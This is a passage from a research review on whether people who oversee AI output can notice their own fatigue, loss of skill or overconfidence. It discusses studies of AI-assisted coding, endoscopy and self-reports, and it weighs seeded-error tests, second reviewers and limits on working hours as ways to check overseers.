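Confidence is sometimes more informative than this. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people judged whether photographs were real or AI-generated, and their accuracy rose from about 30% when their confidence was 2 to 82% when it was 7, the top of the scale. People can probably sense how hard a photograph is to judge, because some fakes look odd and others don't. By contrast, a silent defect is hard to notice until someone runs the right test.

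Reviewers may also do better when they form their own opinion first. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects of quality. They then saw an AI system's scores and rated how much they agreed with each. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which produced 26 usable seeded errors.

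The experts' agreement ratings separated the seeded errors from sound scores moderately well, with a value of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts could compare each AI score with the one they had already given, which most people reviewing an agent's code can't do. The instructions had told them to verify the AI's scores and not copy them. Every expert scored the videos first, so the study can't show how much that step helped. Agreement with an AI is also different from confidence in one's own checking, so the result shows that people can doubt an AI's errors but leaves open whether they can tell when their own judgment is failing.

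### Time, gaze and heart rate

If reviewers can't report a lapse, an instrument might detect it. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked participants' gaze with smart glasses and recorded heart and breathing measures with a watch. Overall, participants made fewer and smaller eye movements on tasks where they fixed a silent defect than on tasks where they missed one. Among the 16 people who fixed one and missed one, most of these differences faded and one reversed. The heart and breathing measures didn't distinguish fixed defects from missed ones, and mainly reflected people becoming calmer as the session went on.

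Time on task looked far more useful. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But anyone who found a defect then had to repair it, which explains some of the extra time. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed a defect (62%) than when they didn't (43%). They may have been reading and thinking, or waiting for the agent to make the repair.

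The times from Kaufman and colleagues are easier to interpret because judging an assertion involves no repair. Their programmers took 123 seconds on average when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they mistakenly accepted one. For correct assertions, right and wrong verdicts took about the same time. Catching an error therefore seems to take extra time, but the difference is much smaller than the gap between 5.8 and 10.8 minutes.

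Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, found that students who spent longer on an AI code-completion tool's suggestions did better on questions that tested whether they were paying attention, while those who more often accepted suggestions with the Tab key did worse. People checking the browser agent, however, took about as long when they missed an error as when they caught one, possibly because they had a target of five minutes for each answer.

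How people reached a verdict may be more informative than how long they took. Kaufman and colleagues also had ten programmers think aloud while judging five assertions each. Of the 12 verdicts based at least partly on a hunch, 7 were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. One programmer said they might be "missing some subtle detail" but still thought the assertion sounded correct. An overseer could notice that they were relying on a hunch even without knowing whether the verdict was right. However, the researchers chose some of these assertions because many people had misjudged them, so hunches may be more accurate on ordinary work.

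### Lapses in fresh reviewers

People missed errors in all these experiments, but none lasted long enough to show a reviewer's judgment declining. Kaufman and colleagues deliberately stopped at ten assertions because participants in a small pilot began to lose attention after that. The browser-agent sessions lasted an hour, and the programmers checking the coding agent improved as they went along.

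Errors were also far more common than in ordinary work. The coding agent's first attempt was defective in two thirds of the tasks, and half of the assertions and browser-agent answers were wrong. People who miss half the errors when errors are this common will probably miss a larger share when they are rare. Reviewers in these experiments were never asked whether they were checking less well than an hour before.

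## Workplace studies of speed, fatigue and skill

People who check AI output in an experiment usually finish within an hour or two. Workers may use the same tools every day for months, long enough to form habits, become exhausted or lose skills. Few workplace studies both measure people's performance and ask them how they think they performed, and the best-known of these is about speed.

### Developers who believed AI had made them faster

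*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. The developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. Before each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it.

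The forecasts implied that AI would cut the developers' time by 24%. After the study, the developers estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The developers themselves recorded how long they spent on each task. Becker and colleagues calculated the slowdown from those records, using the developers' own forecasts to adjust for difficulty. The developers had therefore supplied all the figures that showed the slowdown, yet they still believed AI had sped them up. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so each developer had to imagine how long the other way would have taken. An overseer who wonders whether their judgment has slipped has a similar problem, because they can't review the same work for the first time both in the morning and in the evening.

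The developers were better at judging single tasks, and knew fairly well which ones would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. Similarly, Koriat's students could tell which word pairs they would remember but failed to predict how much they would forget in a week.

It isn't clear why the developers got the overall effect wrong. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and work that feels easy may seem to go quickly. Their estimate was also close to their forecast, so they may have relied on what they already believed. Economists predicted that AI would save even more time (39%), as did machine learning experts (38%).

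### The 2026 update

The slowdown result itself is now out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) described a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones.

| | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
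| From August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals are consistent with no effect, and the estimates have more serious problems with selection and measurement. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble estimating how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, perhaps by much more than estimated, but calls its data "very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

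None of this undoes the misjudgment in 2025, when developers who knew their projects well were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, even after many hours of using it. But 16 developers is a small group, and nobody has shown that developers misjudge their speed as badly today. If developers still thought AI saved them 20% of their time and it now saved 18%, they would be nearly right without having become any better at judging themselves.

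More recent self-reports are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. METR doubts these figures are accurate. It says it knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that collected both self-estimates and experimental results for the same people on the same measure.

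METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR tentatively suggests that its staff lower their estimates because they know about the 2025 trial. If so, they are correcting from general knowledge, as tired people do when they assume that a sleepless night has made them perform worse. They could also be correcting too much, or doing work that AI helps with less.

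### Misjudging speed and misjudging quality

Developers who misjudge how long a task took can still judge correctly whether the code works. Becker and colleagues found that developers submitted code of similar quality with and without AI. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. They were evidently still checking, and nothing in the trial suggests they let more defects through.

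Data from companies suggest that work can speed up while its quality falls. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes a 2025 survey in which most developers felt that AI had boosted their work. Activity logs from the analytics company Faros AI showed that the time spent reviewing the same developers' code was climbing steeply. By May 2026, Faros had data on 22,000 developers. Individual output was still up, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output.

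Bugs per developer may have risen partly because each developer produced more code. The rise in incidents per change is harder to explain this way, although the changes may have become larger. Even so, the figures don't show that developers misjudged the quality of their work, because developers can say that AI has boosted their output without claiming that the output is sound.

### "Brain fry"

People notice tiredness more easily than a drop in their accuracy. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, *Harvard Business Review*, March 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies, conducted by researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. Among the workers who used AI, 14% said they had experienced mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity", according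 to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

Workers described a "buzzing" feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. Those who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. Allwork.Space's *Heavy AI Use Is Causing “Brain Fry” Among Workers, Study Finds* (2026) attributes the greatest strain to constant monitoring rather than to AI use in general.

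After a long session of going back and forth with AI, one finance director "couldn't even comprehend if what I had created even made sense". The director stopped and returned to the work the next day, as an overseer should. This shows that at least some people notice when they are no longer fit to judge.

The survey can't show how common that is, because respondents reported only whether they had *ever* felt this way. A single bad afternoon counts as much as months of exhaustion. The question also named AI as the cause, so respondents had to judge whether AI or something else had tired them out.

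Workers with brain fry reported 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones than other workers, according to UNLEASH (2026). Because the workers reported their own errors, nobody can tell from the survey whether those who felt worst also performed worst. Suppose two groups each make ten major errors a year, but the exhausted group notices seven of its errors and the other notices five. The exhausted group will report 40% more errors, even though both perform equally well. If exhaustion instead makes people overlook their errors, the true gap is larger than the reported one.

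The 86% who didn't report brain fry are not necessarily better overseers. Careful checking is tiring, so an overseer who has drifted into approving things without reading them could truthfully say that AI has never worn them out.

BCG also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it advises companies on adopting AI and can sell help with a problem that good management would solve. Its own summary, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, emphasises how leaders and organisations shape AI use, not how much AI people use. The summary is fairly careful about cause, saying only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion.

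### Endoscopists working without AI

Loss of skill could be harder to feel than fatigue, because it develops slowly and has no obvious symptoms. The most discussed evidence is a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera) found adenomas in fewer of their unassisted examinations after their centres introduced AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a drop of 6.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. After statistical adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

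The study used records of examinations the doctors had already done. Such records show what doctors found but not whether they felt they were searching less well, so the study doesn't show whether anyone noticed a decline.

The doctors would have had difficulty noticing the decline. If the 19 of them divided the 1,443 examinations equally, each did about 42 before AI arrived and 34 after. A doctor would have found adenomas in about 9.7 of those 34 patients at the old rate of 28.4%, and in about 7.6 at the new rate of 22.4%. Chance alone typically shifts such a count by 2.6 in either direction, so even a doctor who kept a careful tally for three months couldn't have told the decline from an ordinary run of healthy patients. Doctors also get no sign at the time that they have missed an adenoma.

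The drop surprised the study's researchers, who told The Hospitalist that they had expected a small effect at most and had assumed that experienced doctors would be less affected. All the participants had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If specialists in the field didn't expect such a decline, the doctors probably had little reason to watch for one in themselves.

Critics doubt that the doctors lost any skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises their main objections. Patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths also didn't fall significantly. However, advanced growths are rare enough that a study of this size could miss a real decline in their detection.

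In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI. The doctors may simply have been busier or more tired. Osmani also questions whether people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they might have changed their habits instead.

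van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, make a related argument. They think doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may redirect their attention to other parts of the examination, which they call "skill reallocation". This needn't do harm, they argue, as long as hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that proper trials should follow.

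Noticing a decline is more useful when the cause is a habit than when it is a lost skill. A doctor who has started waiting for the AI to mark a growth still knows how to search and could go back to searching properly as soon as they noticed, but a doctor who has lost the skill can't fix the problem by noticing it. Results from Norway fit the habit explanation better. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after taking the AI away and found no lasting loss, whereas the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once people stop using AI.

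The Norwegian figures also show how misleading one person's record can be. One experienced doctor's detection rate fell from 36.1% before AI to 28.5% after, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. Of the six experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better. The trial reports no self-assessments, so it doesn't show whether the doctors could tell if they had got better or worse.

### Learning to code with AI

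People can also fail to gain a skill in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run for Anthropic, in which 52 programmers completed two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find out why code is wrong. The result runs against the commercial interest of Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools.

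The quiz measured what people had learned in under an hour, so it can't show whether experienced programmers forget what they know. But the skill that suffered most is one that overseers need. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a similar pattern in aviation, where automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Pilots might easily overlook this decline because they can still fly well by hand.

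Unlike the endoscopy studies, this trial included questions about participants' learning. The group without AI rated their learning higher on a seven-point scale, and they had in fact learned more. In written comments, AI users said they had felt "lazy" and still had "a lot of gaps" in their understanding. Some wished they had paid more attention to how the library worked.

This is encouraging, but a major limitation is that participants answered these questions after the quiz, which both groups found similarly hard. Struggling through 14 questions about a library shows programmers gaps in their knowledge, and they might have felt quite satisfied ten minutes earlier. The groups' averages also don't show whether the people who had learned least knew it. Shen and Tamkin cite a 2024 paper by Macnamara and colleagues whose title asks whether AI assistance speeds up skill decay "without performers'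 awareness". The trial doesn't settle that question, because it didn't study skill decay and participants didn't rate themselves before the quiz.

AI may also have removed the errors that would have alerted people to the gaps. An error message shows a programmer that they have misunderstood something, and the typical participant with AI ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for the typical participant without it.

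Time spent was also a poor guide to learning. Four people who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code took 31 minutes on average, longer than any other group of AI users, and scored 24%, the lowest of all. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the approach may not have caused the difference. Still, someone who spends half an hour struggling with a problem could reasonably believe they have learned from it.

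### Good results can hide weak skills

Outside a trial, few people take a quiz after finishing a task. They see the finished work, and AI can make that look equally good whatever they have learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a competitive programming site that doesn't enforce limits on AI use. The paper notes that a programmer who uses AI in place of practice can produce the same work as one who uses it to practise better. Among users with no link to elite contests, those whose practice records suggested they used AI in place of practice improved more slowly.

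Employers also have difficulty noticing when an overseer's judgment declines. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that workplace data are much better at showing how people use their existing skills than whether they are building new ones. Controlled studies can test people without AI, but only on a small scale. So an overseer who asks their manager whether their judgment has worsened may get an answer based on the same AI-assisted output.

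### Workers who say they think less

Surveys are the most direct way to find out whether workers think AI is changing them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises a survey in which knowledge workers who had more confidence in AI for a task reported less critical thinking, and those who trusted AI more reported less effort on several kinds of mental work. In another survey, Chinese university students who said they depended more on AI also reported less critical thinking and more mental fatigue.

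Software developers have reported similar worries. In *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), 94 survey respondents were concerned about relying on AI too much, 88 about gaps in their knowledge and 87 about poor problem-solving skills. Some interviewees felt less confident about using a technology on their own after AI had helped them build it into their software.

These reports deserve some weight because people have little to gain from telling a researcher that they think less than they should, and they experience their own effort directly. Programmers who checked a coding agent's work also gave somewhat informative ratings of their own thoroughness, but their confidence in the result was almost uninformative. Workers may be able to notice that they are putting in less effort even when they can't tell whether their judgments are getting worse.

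But workers who report thinking less are not necessarily judging worse. Someone who stops checking an AI system's arithmetic may have lost nothing if the arithmetic is always right. The surveys also compare different people at one point in time, and perhaps those who dislike analytical work turn to AI more readily. And when workers say that AI has reduced their effort, they are comparing their work with how they imagine it would be without AI. The developers in METR's study got that comparison wrong.

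Surveys also can't identify workers who have stopped thinking critically without noticing, because they will give the same answer as those who still do. So surveys can show that some workers sense a change in how they work, but not what share of those who have changed can sense it.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) comes closer by questioning people in three waves as their use of AI grew. The share using it for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. For complex problems, confidence in solving them without AI was 63.6% in the final wave, and confidence in verifying the answers was 59.1%. The paper presents these figures as recognition of real limits, and changes in confidence on easier problems as signs of eroding skill. The second interpretation is doubtful, because people who are used to having AI at hand may feel less sure without it while being just as capable.

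Researchers have to test the same people without AI more than once to distinguish a loss of skill from a loss of confidence. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) shows one way. Participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who put more effort into solving puzzles independently improved more. How often they asked for help made no clear difference after adjusting for effort and initial ability. If participants also estimated their scores after each unaided round, researchers could see whether those who got worse had noticed.

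## How far to rely on an overseer's stated confidence

An employer may have to rely mostly on an overseer's word to judge whether the overseer's approvals are sound. How far to trust that word depends on what the overseer is asked, because people seem better at noticing that they are tired or checking less than at noticing that their decisions have got worse.

### What the rules assume about self-awareness

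The EU's AI Act relies partly on overseers knowing their own weaknesses. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must enable overseers "to remain aware" that they may rely on the output automatically or too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and asylum, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

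An overseer can know that people tend to rely too much on AI and still not notice doing it themselves, for example when they approve ten outputs unread. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will think it enough to tell overseers about automation bias. They argue that providers should have to reduce over-reliance in practice, because Article 14 of the Act also requires oversight to be effective.

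Awareness is also hard to enforce because it is an inner state and one bad decision rarely proves bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might examine the time stamps on an overseer's decisions. They add that the organisation using the system controls some causes of over-reliance, such as workload, but the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties.

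Research on effective oversight has a similar gap. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* defines self-control as the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lack it because the job is dull enough to make anyone's mind wander. Self-control in this sense doesn't require self-awareness, and an overseer can lack it without knowing. But someone has to check whether the overseer has it, and one of the paper's suggestions is to train overseers to recognise earlier when they are becoming inattentive.

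Prompts that ask people to stop and think make a related assumption. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, object that such prompts work only if people recognise when a question is outside their competence. They propose that the AI system adjust its warnings to a profile of the user's strong and weak fields. The profile starts from the expertise the user declares, so it still relies partly on self-report, although the system also compares it with what the user asks. Their pilot tested whether four AI models followed the profiles, and involved no overseers.

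### Proof, warning and change from a baseline

An employer can't treat an overseer's confidence at the end of a shift as proof that everything they approved is sound. Programmers who missed a silent defect in a coding agent's work were usually confident in the result, and those judging AI-written assertions were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

If an overseer says, "I'm too tired to check this properly," the employer should usually act on it. The overseer may be wrong, since tired people sometimes exaggerate their decline or assume they must be doing badly. But an unnecessary break or second check does less harm than the serious defect that can get through when an overseer is wrongly confident.

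A self-report can also be useful when the employer compares it with that person's usual ones. Among people living without clocks, alertness ratings predicted reaction times much better once researchers allowed for differences between individuals. Programmers' ratings of their own thoroughness were informative only when compared with the same programmer's other ratings.

An unusually low confidence rating is a reason to look more closely. An ordinary rating is much weaker evidence that all is well. People's confidence is partly habitual, and sleepiness ratings can level off while performance keeps falling. Employers will probably learn more by asking overseers about alertness and effort than about confidence. They could also ask, "Are you checking as carefully as you were this morning?"

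### What a flag and a silence are worth

In a hypothetical workplace, overseers may flag any shift in which they feel unfit to judge. Their judgment is impaired in 10% of shifts, and they flag half of those shifts and 10% of the others. Over 1,000 shifts, they would flag 50 of the 100 impaired shifts and 90 of the other 900.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 50 | 50 | 100 |
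| Not impaired | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |
| Share impaired | 36% | 6% | 10% |

A flag raises the chance of impairment from 10% to 36%. Most flags are still false alarms, but a 36% risk is probably high enough to justify a break or a second reviewer.

When an overseer reports no problem, the chance that they are impaired falls only from 10% to about 6%, because overseers fail to flag half of their impaired shifts. For it to fall to 1%, they would have to flag about 92% of those shifts. Nothing in the research on sleep loss, attention or AI advice suggests that people notice their own impairment that reliably.

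The average can also hide large differences between causes. Suppose that 50 of the 100 impaired shifts involve tiredness and 50 involve a standard that has moved toward the AI system's. If overseers flag 45 of the tired shifts and five of the others, the table stays the same, but 45 of the 50 impaired shifts they miss involve the shifted standard. Their flags don't help detect this kind of decline, because they flag such shifts no more often than sound ones.

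### Measuring with seeded errors

An employer can plant known errors in the work and count how many the overseer catches, which measures a decline in judgment without asking the overseer about it. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

One miss is weak evidence of impairment, however. Suppose an overseer misses 20% of seeded errors when sound and 40% when impaired. If 10% of shifts are impaired, a miss raises the chance of impairment to 18%, half as high as a flag does in the example above. Three misses in a row would raise it to 47%. A flag and a single miss together would raise it to 53%, provided that a flag doesn't make a miss more likely among impaired shifts or among sound ones.

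Showing that someone's catch rate has really fallen takes many more errors. A standard formula gives the number needed in each of two periods:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the catch rates in the two periods. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a 5% chance of reporting a change in either direction when there is none (a false alarm). Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the power of the test).

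The part in square brackets measures how much the two catch rates vary by chance. If the rate falls from 80% to 60%, this part is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.40. The formula then gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.40 / 0.20² = 78.4,

or about 80 seeded errors in each period. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, small declines are much harder to detect. A fall from 80% to 70% would take about 290 errors per period, while one from 80% to 40% would take only 20.

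Suppose a reviewer judges 200 outputs a day and one in 50 contains a seeded error. The reviewer then sees four seeded errors a day, so the employer needs 20 working days to collect results on 80 errors, and 40 to compare one set of 80 with the next. Comparing the reviewer's mornings with their evenings also takes 40 days if the seeded errors are split evenly between the two. That comparison would show whether this reviewer usually does worse in the evening, but not whether they are unfit to review on a particular evening.

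With a long record, later checks need fewer errors. If the employer already knows the reviewer's normal catch rate precisely, about 36 new errors are enough to detect the fall from 80% to 60%. Spreading the errors across a team also reduces the number each person sees, but the results then show only whether the team as a whole has declined.

Reviewing 160 seeded errors at two minutes each takes a little over five hours. Inventing that many believable errors may take far longer, and someone must make sure that none reaches a customer after a reviewer approves it.

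A catch rate alone can also mislead, because an overseer who rejects everything catches every seeded error. The employer also needs to count how often overseers reject sound work. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, includes a clean copy of every paper for this reason.

Ordinary work records are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that don't get longer when the work becomes more complex. They also suggest tracking whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Such signs justify a closer look but don't prove a decline. For example, the specialists reading mammograms in England sped up during their sessions without a significant fall in cancer detection.

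### Second reviewers, limits on hours and alertness tests

From December 2027, the AI Act will require at least two competent people to separately confirm any match made by a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

A second reviewer helps most when the two miss different errors. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 84%. A second reviewer helps less with errors that are hard for everyone. Only one of 12 programmers fixed the coding agent's mistake about back-to-back classes, and at that rate two programmers working separately would both miss it 84% of the time. Two overseers who have spent months with the same AI system may also have picked up the same mistaken standard.

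Reviewers with different strengths should catch more errors together than any one of them would alone. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also increase with more reviewers.

Sharing oversight can make each overseer less careful. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applied its oversight framework to a hiring system with two official overseers and found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other. The paper also recommends further layers of oversight, in which other people review records collected over days or weeks. Those records might show a slow decline that can't be seen in any single decision.

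Limits on hours protect overseers who don't realise they are tired. Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, shared shifts for long tasks, and rotation between work with and without AI. To set a limit, employers need to know when performance starts to fall. *The Association between Working Hours with Vigilance and Executive Function* provides this kind of data for intensive-care nurses, who took a three-minute attention test before their day and night shifts and again after four, eight and 12 hours.

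For someone approving an agent's commands, the number of approvals may matter more than the hours worked. Anthropic's testers were less likely to block a dangerous command after 50 or more prompts, so a cap on prompts might help. But most testers let the command through even early in a session, so limits can't make up for poor checking at the start.

Tests of alertness are another option. The nurses took a short version of the psychomotor vigilance task, which sleep-loss researchers use. In *Reliability and validity of a 3-min psychomotor vigilance task*, response speeds on the three-minute version correlated with those on the ten-minute version at 0.72 to 0.89. The short test detected the effects of sleep loss and alcohol. It correlated robustly with performance on three of four aviation-related tasks, but less strongly with a transport task.

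Some workplaces have tried such tests on duty. Mollicone, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test*, had air ambulance crews test themselves at different points in their schedules and counted 12 or more errors as a failure. Testing during live work is harder. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* rules it out for air traffic controllers because several minutes of testing would divert the attention it is meant to measure. Overseers of AI agents could take the test before a shift or during a break, as long as the agent waits.

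Passing an alertness test shows only that someone is alert. An overseer who has lost skill or adopted the AI system's mistakes could respond to every signal on time and still approve bad work. Alertness tests are best for finding tired overseers who feel fine, and should not replace tests with seeded errors.

### Can training make self-reports more accurate?

*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports the most relevant trial. Without AI help, 241 people judged from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and said how confident they were. After ten practice profiles, each person judged 20 more under one of four conditions.

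Before stating their confidence, one group had to explain what might favour the opposite answer and why they might be wrong. Another could bet up to ten coins on each answer, though ten coins were worth only five cents. A third judged 20 extra profiles beforehand and learned after each one whether they had been right and whether they had been over- or underconfident. They also saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. The control group answered without any of these additions.

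The researchers sorted answers by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was significantly smaller with reflection prompts or feedback than in the control group, but not with betting. All three methods improved accuracy. Some of the feedback group's improvement may have come from the 20 extra profiles, which gave people more practice with the correct answers.

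People in the control group had the worst calibration, yet they considered their confidence more appropriate than people in the reflection and feedback groups considered theirs. An overseer's belief that they know their own limits is therefore weak evidence that they do. The prompts and feedback may also have led people to doubt themselves slightly more than necessary.

In a separate study of 94 people who did receive AI advice, those with larger calibration gaps made more wrong final decisions, both when the AI was wrong (correlation 0.34) and when it was right (0.40). These moderate correlations don't show that better calibration would prevent the mistakes, because people who are bad at judging incomes will tend to have larger gaps and also make more wrong decisions.

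Feedback on one person's calibration needs more data than it might seem. If someone is perfectly calibrated at 75% confidence, their accuracy on four answers will differ from 75% by about 16 points on average through luck alone. An overseer who received a chart based on 20 answers, split into five groups of four, could easily try to correct a problem they don't have.

The trial lasted about 20 minutes and was not designed to test whether people notice a decline. Feedback has better support as a way to maintain performance, and it reduced the decline in two of three attention experiments. Programmers caught more silent defects after seeing their earlier results, and people given money and feedback rejected more faulty AI advice, but neither group's confidence clearly changed.

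An employer could reasonably give overseers regular feedback, but should check whether they then catch more errors rather than assume their self-ratings have become reliable. Reflection prompts are harder to recommend for a tired overseer, because people in the income trial found them more mentally demanding than the other methods. The researchers also think the prompts are unsuitable for quick decisions.

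### Objections to checking the overseers

Planted errors may not resemble real ones. In Litvak's test, the AI systems' catch rates ranged from 30% to 71%, and the seven errors that none of them caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A test with more omissions would have lowered every system's catch rate. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* planted only four errors in each altered copy, at different levels of severity, to make the papers more realistic. It also warns that its mix may not match the errors that occur naturally.

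This objection is serious if an employer wants to know what share of real errors an overseer catches. It matters less for measuring a decline, because the same unrepresentative test can still show that someone has got worse. The errors must be equally hard in both periods, which an employer can arrange by preparing one large set of errors and randomly assigning each one to a period.

Even then, the test can miss a decline that affects only kinds of error nobody planted. An overseer who has adopted an AI system's mistaken standard might catch every planted typo but keep approving work that follows that standard. The best errors to plant are probably real mistakes that the same system made and someone discovered later.

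Planting test errors also makes errors more common, which may make overseers more alert than usual and inflate the measured catch rate. Employers can limit this effect by planting few errors, but measuring the catch rate then takes longer.

Monitoring is also intrusive. Mitchell and colleagues accept that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge workers' performance. They also warn that a measure can stop being useful once people have a reason to improve their score on it. Reviewers rewarded for long reviews, for example, can leave the work open on their screens, and those rewarded only for catching errors can reject anything that looks slightly doubtful. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly point out that attempts to reduce automation bias can lead people to dismiss good AI output.

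These are good reasons to restrict the data, but not to stop measuring. An employer could tell overseers that it plants errors, show each person their own results first and keep those results out of pay decisions. Overseers would also benefit, since they often have no other way to find out what they missed. The work can be unrewarding without such information. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, people who checked an AI system's grading often went through every test individually, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

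Overseers may also stop speaking up if their employer doesn't trust what they say about themselves. In the flagging example, suppose overseers become half as likely to flag any shift, so that they flag 25 of the 100 impaired shifts and 45 of the 900 sound ones. A flagged shift still has a 36% chance of being impaired. But 75 impaired shifts now go unflagged instead of 50, and the chance that an unflagged shift is impaired rises from 6% to 8%.

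An employer can avoid much of this harm by believing overseers who say their judgment is slipping and doubting only those who say it is fine. It should let overseers stop without proving that they are impaired, and it shouldn't punish false alarms, which make up most of the flags in the example even when everyone is honest. Paperwork alone could discourage people from stopping. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* warns that overseers who must file a report whenever they overrule an AI system may let its output stand instead, and overseers who had to justify every request for a break might likewise keep working.
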